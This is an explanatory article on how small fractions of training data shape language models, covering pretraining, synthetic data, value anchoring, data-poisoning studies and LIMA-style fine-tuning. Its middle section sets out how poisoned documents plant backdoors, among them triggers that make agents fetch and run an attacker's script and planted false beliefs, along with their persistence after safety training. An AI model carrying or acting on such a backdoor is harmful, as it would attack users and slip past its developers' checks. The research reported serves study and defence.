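# How small fractions of training data change language model behavior, and whether a small human share can anchor values

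## What does it mean for a small share of data to shape a model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text rather than writing its behavior by hand. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its predictions resemble that text, so its behavior depends heavily on where the text came from, how much came from each source, and the order in which it was used. Even a tiny share of the text can have a noticeable effect. About 250 planted documents can teach a model a hidden behavior, and roughly a thousand well-chosen examples can turn a raw text predictor into something that answers like an assistant.

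Most of the research behind such findings deals with hidden triggers, writing style, adopted personas and test scores. A model's values are the things it tends to favor, refuse or put first when aims conflict, and this research bears on them mostly by analogy. Whether the analogy holds has become a pressing question because AI models now generate a large part of the text used to train later models. Human writing may end up as a small part of the total, and it is an open question whether that would be enough to keep a model's values where people want them.

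### How a model is trained

A model processes text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), used here as a running example, documents a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and their training data. The larger models in the family have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.

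The numbers that determine a model's output are its parameters, and a large model has billions of them. They start at random values, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so at first the output is gibberish. Then comes pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict each token of a huge corpus from the tokens before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the goal as a formula. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training tries to make this sum as large as possible, averaged over the corpus:

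log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

Each P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The training program calculates which direction of change in each parameter would raise the sum, then moves the parameter slightly in that direction. It repeats this with the next batch of text.

Suppose a training document contains the words "Lying to a friend is wrong", and the model, having seen the first five words, gives "wrong" a probability of 40%. The training step raises the score of "wrong" and lowers the scores of all the alternatives. The increase in the raw score of the correct token is proportional to one minus its probability, which is 0.6 here and 0.01 for a token the model expected with 99% confidence. Text that repeats what a model already predicts therefore changes it very little. An unfamiliar sentence can change it sixty times as much, which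 is one reason to doubt that influence depends only on the quantity of data.

Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true or decent. *K2-Horizon* describes a document as a dataset in which every token is a label for the text before it. The K2 Team therefore kept AI-written mathematical solutions without checking their answers, reasoning that a solution that ends wrongly still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps and techniques, and that a few wrong tokens are ordinary noise. That seems reasonable for arithmetic, but it is much less clear whether a few bad moral judgments in a vast corpus would have as little effect.

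Pretraining takes most of the computing power. The largest K2 model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and four of the smaller ones on 22 trillion. This produces a base model, which has a great deal of knowledge but little ability to use it on request.

Midtraining comes next, with the same objective but less text, selected more carefully to include more long documents, reasoning, code and examples of following instructions. The largest K2 model used about 1.9 trillion tokens at this stage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a more typical size of 100 to 500 billion tokens and says midtraining is meant more to prepare the model for reinforcement learning than to add knowledge. It cites an experiment called OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models but failed entirely on Llama models. The Qwen base models already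 tended to correct themselves, unlike the Llama ones.

Post-training is all the training that happens after the base model is finished. Its simplest form is fine-tuning, in which developers show the model example requests with good responses, and next-token training makes it more likely to produce responses like those. This works poorly for qualities such as safety, politeness and tone, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out are hard to express as a single correct answer. Preference optimization instead has people choose the better of two or more responses to the same request. In the standard version, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. A newer method, direct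 preference optimization, learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning is the usual tool for that adjustment, but it does not need human preferences. The model attempts a task, something scores the result, and the update makes successful attempts more likely. The scorer can be a reward model or a program that checks whether code runs. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work with checkable answers, which removes one of the places where human judgment enters. The same work stresses that reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes. Earlier data therefore determines much of what the later stages have to work with.

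The order of these steps varies. For its largest model, the K2 Team ran reinforcement learning on five specialized copies, merged them into one, and then did a last round of fine-tuning on about 330 billion tokens. That is under 2% of the amount of text used in pretraining and midtraining, but the percentage doesn't reflect that this round was the last to change the model's parameters.

### Share, count and effect

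Discussions of small datasets tend to confuse three quantities. A source's share is its percentage of the training set, measured in tokens or examples. Its count is the absolute number of documents or examples it contains. Its effect is the difference it makes to the model's behavior. The clean way to measure this is to train one model with the source and another without it.

A small share of a corpus can supply most of its text on a particular subject. Suppose people wrote 1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus, which is 100 billion tokens, or about a million books. If their text is a mix of manuals, sports results, source code and occasional arguments about right and wrong, perhaps one token in a thousand bears on values. If the AI-written 99% has the same proportion, people supply 100 million of the 10 billion relevant tokens, which is still 1%. But if the human text consists entirely of ethical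 argument and accounts of good conduct, and the AI-written text is unchanged, people supply 100 billion of the 109.9 billion relevant tokens, or about 91%.

A fixed number of documents becomes a smaller share of a corpus as the corpus grows. If 250 documents have a thousand tokens each, they make up 0.0025% of a corpus of 10 billion tokens and a thousandth of that share in a corpus of 10 trillion. Only experiments can settle whether the documents' effect depends on their count or their share. If it depends on share, a developer can counteract unwanted documents by adding more text, but if it depends on count, the extra text gives no protection.

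The training objective suggests when each should matter. Suppose that after a certain stretch of text, 99% of documents continue one way and 1% another. The sum in the formula is highest when the model predicts the two continuations with probabilities of 99% and 1%. So if a small source covers the same situations as the rest of the corpus, its continuations get a small share of the probability. But if a phrase occurs only in the small source, that source supplies every example of what comes next and can determine the prediction, however large the rest of the corpus is. Real models follow this only approximately, because they generalize from one context to similar ones and never fit the data exactly. Still, the relevant share seems to be a source's share of the texts that deal with the same thing. That is hard to measure for values, since opinions about honesty, for example, appear in novels,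 customer complaints and comments on code.

The effect of a given share of data may depend on the size of the model. The K2 Team compared several mixes of pretraining data, including a web-heavy mix with 4.1% of its tokens in instruction-style data and another with 13.1%. In test runs on models with 1.5 billion parameters, the mix with more instruction data averaged 40.5 over 13 benchmarks, and the web-heavy mix averaged 36.6. When the team extrapolated to a model about twenty times as large, the web-heavy mix was predicted to score higher, at 57.4 against 55.1, and the team chose it. The mixes also differed in how much web text and mathematics they contained, so the share of instruction data may not explain the reversal. The benchmarks measure accuracy, so the result bears on values only by analogy, but it suggests caution in applying findings about data shares from small models to large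 ones.

The K2 corpus also contains a small slice directly related to values. One of its datasets consists of assistant conversations turned into plain text, with 32.2 million documents and 79.5 billion tokens. That is about 0.4% of a 22-trillion-token corpus if each document appears once. Safety is one of seven subjects the conversations cover, and an AI model wrote most of the answers. If safety took up only a tenth of the conversations, it would make up about 0.04% of the corpus, or more than three million documents. Neither number measures how much those documents affect the model, though the share could seem negligible and the count plentiful.

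### Why the question arises now

Synthetic data is training text written by an AI model. A few years ago it was a supplement, but in *K2-Horizon* it makes up nearly half of the pretraining corpus, about 10 trillion of 22 trillion tokens. Human and synthetic text are hard to separate even in that corpus, because the K2 Team's "web" category includes AI-written rephrasings of web pages and question-and-answer pairs that a model derived from them.

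Much of this material is mathematics and code with no obvious moral content, but some of it is closer to moral reasoning. The team had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, write 1.1 billion documents that demonstrate behaviors such as planning under constraints, weighing alternatives and reasoning from evidence, on the grounds that web text seldom shows them. Another model therefore wrote some of the corpus's explicit lessons in how to deliberate, and text can carry its author's habits. When GPT-OSS-120B composed programming exercises for the same corpus, it ended 73% of them with "Good luck!", often followed by a rocket emoji. The team noticed the phrase and removed it, but a habit of moral judgment would be much harder to spot.

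AI models also act as graders. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists language models' judgments as a common form of preference data, and notes that they scale well but may pass on the model's biases. An AI grader can therefore influence its successor's values without writing any of the text the successor imitates.

AI systems also do a growing part of the research itself. OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so better models may not explain the whole rise. OpenAI staff credited the company's coding agent, Codex, with helping to produce key ideas for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. By Anthropic's own, rather different measure,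 its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). But an agent that writes the code for a data pipeline can affect which texts the next model is trained on, in addition to any text it contributes.

### Anchor and overwriting

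An anchor is data that developers keep in each round of training so that a model's values stay near those the data expresses. Suppose a company trains a new model every year. The previous year's model generates 99% of the training data, and the other 1% is always the same human-written collection. The anchor works if the tenth model still has roughly the values that the collection expresses.

Overwriting is the loss or replacement of a learned disposition through other or later training data. It can happen within a single mix, when most of the text conflicts with a small part of it on the same questions. It can also happen between stages, because each stage directly changes the model the previous one produced. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the finished model as a set of nested steps, with post-training applied to the result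 of midtraining, midtraining to the result of pretraining, and pretraining to random numbers. A new generation that starts again from random numbers, however, has no old values in its parameters to lose. The previous model can influence it only through the text that model wrote, the grades it gave and the research decisions it contributed to.

The experiments on small datasets give reason for both hope and concern. If a few hundred documents or a thousand examples can reshape a model, then people need not produce as much training data as AI systems do, and a modest, carefully chosen set of human data, included in every round of training, could keep the model's values stable. But a thousand AI-written examples should be able to undo what a thousand human examples taught, and they are far cheaper to produce. This might even happen by accident, through a slant in synthetic data that nobody noticed.

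Both readings assume that a small share of data can strongly affect a model, so more evidence of this cannot decide between them. Deciding requires experiments that test a small dataset against opposing influences, either a much larger body of text that favors different answers to the same questions or later training toward different behavior.

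## How few poisoned documents can plant a hidden behavior?

Some of the most exact measurements of how a few documents can change a model come from computer security. Anyone can put text on the web, and AI developers collect trillions of tokens of it, so security researchers want to know how much an attacker would have to write to change a model. They call a training document planted for this purpose a poisoned document. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, a learned behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or context. The attack success rate is how often a backdoored model shows the planted behavior when the trigger is present.

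Backdoors are also useful for studying the effects of small datasets in general. A model that never saw the planted documents almost never shows the behavior, so when the behavior appears, those documents almost certainly caused it. Honesty is harder to trace to particular documents because every large corpus teaches it to some extent. Since backdoors differ from values in this way, most of the results below apply to values only by analogy. One experiment, on product preferences and false beliefs, is more directly relevant.

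### From shares to counts

The idea that a fixed number of poisoned examples might be enough is older than today's chatbots. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) planted examples that taught models that match images with captions to misclassify any picture carrying a small patch. They kept the number of planted examples fixed while they changed the size of the training set. With 300 poisoned examples, the attack worked about equally well at every size they tried, from 50,000 examples to 3 million, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it worked just as well up to a million examples, then weakened at two and three million.

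Carlini and Terzis interpret this as a threshold effect, in which the dataset can grow without weakening the attack once a model has seen a planted example often enough. But their 75 examples were enough in a dataset of one million images and too few in one of two million, so the threshold seems to depend somewhat on how much else the model has to learn. They also found larger models easier to poison. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

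Research on language models continued to measure poisoning as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They argued that a real attacker could reach that share. Earlier work had estimated that someone could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia shortly before its regular public snapshots. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they drew on, so such edits could poison nearly 0.3% of that corpus.

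The researchers planted four behaviors, each in its own set of models. For three of them, a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat the private text in a prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favor certain products or certain false statements. The researchers then post-trained every model on clean data, using fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization. Every behavior survived except compliance with harmful requests, and even that trigger still often made the model write incoherent text. The gibberish behavior was the most persistent. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, some post-trained models produced gibberish on every prompt that contained the trigger, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%.

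Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, replicated two of these backdoors while running ten unrelated experiments in a single 210-billion-token training run. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens taught their model to repeat its prompt, and 0.01% taught it to produce gibberish. They tested the model before any safety training, so their results support the finding that pretraining can install a backdoor, but not the finding that the backdoor survives safety training.

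Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% of the data was always a million tokens, and their results cannot show whether the attack depends on the share of poisoned tokens or their number. To poison a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, an attacker would have to write 150 million tokens if the share matters, but only a million if the number does.

### The 250-document experiment

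In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of a fixed computing budget. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice the usual amount, so the smallest corpus had 6 billion tokens. They trained each of the eight pairings of model and corpus with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and repeated each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 training runs.

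Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The team scattered these documents at random through the corpus. They chose gibberish because they could measure this backdoor at any point in pretraining, while most others become measurable only after fine-tuning.

Their measure was perplexity, which is closely related to the sum that pretraining tries to maximize. For a text of n tokens it is

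perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] )

Perplexity is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens in a text, so random text scores higher than fluent text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The team had the model continue 300 text openings with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which they judged the text to be noticeably degraded.

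With 250 poisoned documents, every model passed that threshold and ended with an increase of more than 200. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the 600-million-parameter model's normal training data, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion in the largest model's. At roughly 100,000 tokens per book, the poisoned share of the largest model's data is about four books among 2.6 million.

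The curves in Anthropic's summary of the work show that, with 250 planted documents, the smallest model picked up the backdoor latest and most weakly. It ended with an increase of about 240, while the 7-billion and 13-billion models reached 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes largely overlapped. If share were what mattered, the smallest model should have been the easiest to poison, since the planted documents made up about twenty times as much of its corpus as of the largest model's.

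One hundred poisoned documents failed in every model, probably because those runs ended at about the point where learning would have started. The same curves show that, in runs with more poison, the two largest models began to produce gibberish after seeing roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after 150 to 250. The next number the team tried after 100 was 250, so the real minimum for this behavior probably lies between them and differs somewhat with model size.

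The clearest evidence comes from the smallest model, because there Souly and colleagues varied only the amount of clean text. Whether trained on half the usual corpus, all of it or twice as much, the model began producing gibberish after about the same number of poisoned documents. This covers only a fourfold range. The main comparison covers a much wider range, but the model grows along with the corpus. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so extra clean text might weaken the hidden behavior while the extra parameters make up for it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that two such effects together could produce a constant count. This possibility matters little to an attacker who targets ever larger models trained on ever larger corpora, but it matters more to anyone asking what would happen if a company kept its model the same size and added ten times as much AI-written text.

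### Other behaviors, and the spacing of examples

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint saved halfway through. Across poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate depended almost entirely on how many poisoned documents the model had seen so far.

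In a related test, they resumed Pythia's training from three points, the last of which came after four times as much clean text as the first. Each time, the model learned the backdoor from about four batches made up entirely of poisoned documents. A batch is the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters, and Pythia's batches hold 1,024. The number of poisoned documents was therefore about 4,000 rather than 250, but it again did not depend on how much clean text the model had already seen.

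Part of the reason may be how the poisoned documents are spread across training batches. When the team packed more of them into each batch, the model needed more in total. They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on the planted material, and that extra copies within one step add little. Putting 500 copies in a single batch changes the parameters once, in a direction averaged over the batch, while putting them in 500 separate batches changes the parameters 500 times, with each change building on the ones before. In an ordinary corpus, 250 scattered documents nearly always fall into different batches, so the number of documents roughly equals the number of steps that include one. If the hypothesis also holds for human-written texts meant to steady a model's values, spreading them through training should work better than putting them all in one block.

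The backdoor faded slowly when the team continued training Pythia on clean text alone. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in clean training weakened it by about the same amount. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed in, even though every version had started with a success rate near 100%. Because the team tested only three mixtures, it drew no conclusion about which kind lasts longest. The backdoor also became more precise as it weakened, which an attacker would welcome. At first the model sometimes reacted to strings that merely resembled the trigger, but further clean training stopped this.

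The fine-tuning experiments dealt with something nearer to a value, namely whether a model helps with harmful requests. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse such requests unless the trigger was present. They varied the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples was again what determined success. They then looked for a formula to fit the results. With n examples in total, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grew roughly as

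log(log n)

Under the formula fitted to the Llama runs, increasing the training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only three or four. The team cautioned that other formulas could fit the results about as well.

For every poisoned example, the fine-tuning set contained exactly one refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger. The harmless instruction data grew a hundredfold, but it has no bearing on whether to refuse. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant examples hardly dilute a backdoor. It doesn't show what a hundredfold increase in refusals would do, which limits what we can conclude from it about values.

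The count also depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model's parameters. When the team taught GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch to German, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value. The count is therefore near-constant only for a given behavior and training recipe.

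In a last set of tests, the team trained backdoored models on examples that directly opposed the planted behavior, which weakened quickly. As a stand-in for safety training, these examples taught the models to answer in English even when the question was in German. About a hundred examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. The team did not test realistic post-training, so the results don't show whether a backdoor planted with 250 documents would remain in a finished product. The broader tendency of fine-tuned models to drift back toward their pretraining behavior, known as elasticity, raises the same question about whether good behaviors would last.

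### From gibberish to actions

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor could survive the training that turns a model into an agent, whose output a computer runs as commands. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then post-trained each model on clean data, using fine-tuning, preference optimization, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The planted behavior was to output a command that downloads and runs a script from an attacker's server. In one version, the trigger was a rare string of characters placed in material attached to an unrelated task. In the other, it was an ordinary-looking kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request.

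The team gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if the planted command appeared at least once. They reasoned that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success. They also reported the success rate for single attempts. The figures below are for the finished agents.

| Model size | File path, at least once in 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
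|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Agents built from unpoisoned models never produced the command, and the poisoned ones almost never did so without the trigger. Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and fine-tuning made it work more often. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate for the file path rose from 30% before fine-tuning to 92% after. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the conversation format, which a base model has not yet learned.

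If every attempt by the 1.7-billion-parameter model had the same 10.9% chance of success, 32 attempts would produce at least one success on 97.5% of prompts (1 − 0.891³² = 0.975). The actual figure was 51.9%, so the successes must have clustered on certain prompts or in certain training runs. The three runs at that size did vary widely, from 24% to 84%. One success in 32 attempts is alarming for a security team, but the single-attempt rate better describes what a model is disposed to do, and by that measure only the largest model showed the behavior with any regularity.

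The kind of poisoned document mattered as well as the size of the model. When the team compared two kinds at the same 0.1% share, the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate for the file path was 92.7% with one and 3.2% with the other. That difference was bigger than the one they got from making the model nearly seven times as large. How a document presents its lesson can evidently matter more than the share or number of such documents, and that seems likely to hold for documents written with good intentions too.

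### How constant is the count?

The main runs by Hu and colleagues all used 100 billion tokens, so they share a limitation with those of Zhang and colleagues, which is that the share and number of poisoned documents rise and fall together. When the team lowered the share for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, the success rate fell from 20% of prompts in the comparison run to 0.8% at a share of 0.01%. It was 1.4% at 0.0005%, but each of these figures comes from a single run, and the team attributed the slight rise to noise. The lowest share amounted to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues had used slightly less text to make a model three times as large reliably produce gibberish.

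In additional runs, Hu and colleagues scaled each model's corpus with its size, from 15 to 100 billion tokens. At all three sizes, 250 poisoned documents had no effect. Larger counts gave no steady pattern. With the rare string, 50,000 poisoned documents produced success rates of 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. These were single runs, and repeated runs of this attack varied a lot, so they neither establish nor rule out a constant count for this behavior. They do show that the 250 documents that were enough to plant gibberish are not enough for a complex action that has to survive post-training.

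Corpus size is another limit. Souly and colleagues went up to 260 billion tokens, and the K2 Team's 22-trillion-token corpus is about 85 times as large. With 250 poisoned documents, one would appear about every billion tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus, but only every 88 billion in the K2 corpus. The longer gap could matter because models forget. When Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted individual batches of ordinary text into training, the model's predictions for those texts improved sharply and then sank back to the level of a model that had never been trained on them. If a backdoor also fades between poisoned documents, there should be some corpus size at which 250 are too few, as 75 were in Carlini and Terzis's experiment with two million images. Experiments have not yet shown where that point lies, and larger models may forget more slowly.

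Anthropic says in its summary that it remains unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviors, such as bypassing safety training. There is good evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant for simple behaviors with a distinctive trigger, in models of up to 13 billion parameters trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Applying the finding beyond those conditions is extrapolation, but attackers and defenders can reasonably take it seriously.

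### Why a trigger is an easier target than a value

If a source's influence depends on its share of the text on the same subject, a few hundred documents can easily be enough to plant a backdoor. The trigger occurs only in the poisoned documents, so they make up all of the relevant data.

Unlike a backdoor trigger, a value applies in contexts that much of the other training data also covers. Suppose someone planted 250 documents in which people lie to their friends and the narrator approves. These would be a tiny fraction of the training data about lying to friends, most of which takes a different view, so they should have a correspondingly tiny effect. Tying the approval to some unusual context could make the documents more effective, but that would plant a backdoor and leave the model's general view of lying unchanged.

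The results for harmful requests fit this account. Zhang and colleagues' safety training included many examples of how to respond to a harmful request but none of how to respond to a string that calls for gibberish. Afterward, the backdoor for harmful requests was gone, but the gibberish backdoor remained. Another possible reason, they suggest, is that their models had too little training to learn a pattern as complex as a coherent answer to a dangerous question.

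How reliably a planted behavior appears seems to depend on how much other data teaches the model a different response in the same situation. This may explain the agent study's apparently contrary result, in which the ordinary file path worked far better than the rare string. The file paths came up in requests to set something up, where downloading and running a script is natural. The rare string was attached to tasks such as listing recently changed files, for which the model had learned an obvious right answer. The planted command therefore had competition from other data in the corpus, even though the rare string had none.

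Some lessons are harder to learn than others, even without competing text. Bordt and Pawelczyk taught their 1.5-billion-parameter model facts about things that do not exist, such as a fictional government of Mars, so no other text could contradict them. Their algorithm added more paraphrases whenever the model fell behind a target. By the end it had inserted about 6.5 million tokens for each of four short texts, roughly fifteen times the length of 250 poisoned documents, and the model could answer a quarter of the questions about them. The target rose slowly by design, so this figure is not the minimum needed. Still, a disposition to be fair is much more to learn than a few facts about an invented government.

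Some hidden behaviors are also hard to measure in a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so a harmful continuation of a harmful request is normal. Souly and colleagues said they did not test a harmful-compliance backdoor in pretraining because they could not have told whether it had worked until after safety training. The same applies to most values. The count of 250 documents comes from a behavior that researchers can see in a base model. Finding a matching count for a value would require running the complete training pipeline for every number of documents tried.

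Zhang and colleagues' experiment with no trigger comes closest to planting a value. They chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, and planted conversations in which an assistant always preferred one printer brand to another, or always said that California is larger than Texas. After clean post-training, the models leaned consistently toward the planted answers for any user who asked. Here the rest of the corpus could contradict some of the planted answers, since web text does mention the size of Texas.

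The poisoned text made up 0.1% of the corpus, or 100 million tokens. If it was divided evenly among the comparisons, each had about a million tokens, more than twice what Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor. There also can't be many passages on the web that compare those two printer brands. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller shares only for gibberish, so their work doesn't establish the minimum share needed to change a belief. The preference persisted when they reworded the same comparisons, so it did not depend on exact phrasing. A value would also have to carry over to questions the documents didn't cover.

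## What can a thousand curated examples teach?

Fine-tuning is a closer parallel to teaching values than poisoning is, because developers use it to change how a model answers everyone, without a trigger, and want the lessons to carry over to requests that the examples don't cover. A thousand well-chosen examples can clearly change a model's style, but whether they can add skill is more disputed. The early evidence on values comes mainly from one experiment with 80 short texts.

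### LIMA's thousand examples

The claim that a thousand examples are enough goes back to Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), who in *LIMA* fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on exactly 1,000 prompt-response pairs, about 750,000 tokens in total. They used no reinforcement learning or human preference data.

Most of the examples came from the web. The team took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from a Reddit forum for creative writing. Another 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the last 200 themselves. They wanted varied questions with answers in a consistent voice. For instance, they kept only highly rated Stack Exchange answers of moderate length, and dropped any in the first person.

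Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with the leading models of April 2023 on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of the prompts. The figure was 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. These percentages include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer on the other 57% of prompts. LIMA also tended to beat the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 AI-written examples.

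To find out what made the small set work, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness on a six-point scale. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. The model also scored higher when trained on varied Stack Exchange questions than on wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something, although the two sources differ in other ways too. Using up to sixteen times as many examples made no clear difference.

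A handful of examples could also add a specific ability. None of the thousand examples was a conversation with several turns, and in ten test chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the team added 30 dialogues and fine-tuned the base model again, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach conversation from nothing, so the base model had presumably learned most of it already.

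LIMA's safety results, the part of the paper closest to values, are much less impressive. Thirteen of the training examples showed the assistant refusing a harmful or offensive request, wholly or in part, and explaining why. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When someone asked what to slip into a neighbor's dog's food to keep it quiet, the model recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. There was no comparison model trained without the thirteen refusals, so it's hard to say how much they contributed even to the safe answers.

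### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and that alignment, by which they mean training a model to serve users, teaches it which style and format to use. Given the question "How do I make an omelette?", a base model may continue with a recipe, a joke or more questions, since all of these follow such questions on the web. The model already learned the recipe in pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to make it the most likely continuation.

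As fine-tuning went on, the model got worse at predicting other Stack Exchange text, yet its own answers improved. This fits the account above, since the model seems to have been narrowing its range of styles rather than learning more about the world.

Changing a few words can be enough to change an answer's style. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that alignment training mostly affects the first tokens of an answer. In an example from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), opening with "To find" leads a model to work through a problem in steps. Every later token depends on the opening, so a small stylistic change can affect the whole answer and sometimes make it more accurate. Style and skill are therefore harder to separate than the hypothesis suggests.

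Values don't clearly belong to either of the hypothesis's two categories. A base model can imitate both an honest adviser and a crook, because its training data includes text by and about both. If fine-tuning can select the honest adviser as easily as it selects numbered lists, good values should be easy to teach, but it should be just as easy to select the crook.

### Pleasing a judge and getting the answer right

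LIMA was evaluated mostly by having people or models judge its answers, and such judges may reward style more than substance. Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) checked this in *LIMIT*, using open base models of 7 and 30 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some copies on LIMA's thousand examples and others on collections of more than 56,000 examples, which included many short factual questions and other standard language tasks. They then had GPT-4 compare how the models answered LIMA's test prompts, and tested the models on 34 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

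GPT-4 chose the larger LIMA-trained model over the one trained on 56,200 examples in 61% of comparisons. On the benchmarks, the LIMA-trained models beat the untuned base models, but the models trained on the big collections did better. Their advantage didn't come from the size of the collections. When the 30-billion-parameter model was trained on a random thousand of the 56,200 examples, it matched the benchmark performance of the full set, although GPT-4 chose its answers much less often. The smaller model needed 5,000 examples to match the full set.

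When Jha and colleagues combined LIMA's thousand examples with the random thousand, the larger model kept nearly all of the benchmark gains, and GPT-4 rated it almost level with the model trained on LIMA alone. The model learned roughly what each small set contained, and neither set weakened the other's effect much. Similarly, harmless instruction data barely weakened the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. Jha's team didn't repeat its training runs, and GPT-4 is known to favor long answers with bullet points, which the LIMA-trained models tended to write.

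In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on LIMA's examples and another on a thousand grade-school math problems. On new math problems, the LIMA-trained copy got 14.7% right and the math-trained copy got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy 84.4% of the time and the math-trained copy 0.24% of the time. When an AI judge is used to measure values, a considerate tone could pass for good judgment in the same way.

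Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of examples. Errors of format mostly disappeared after about 100, as the hypothesis predicts, but errors of reasoning kept falling as they added more. Scores on each task roughly followed a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b)

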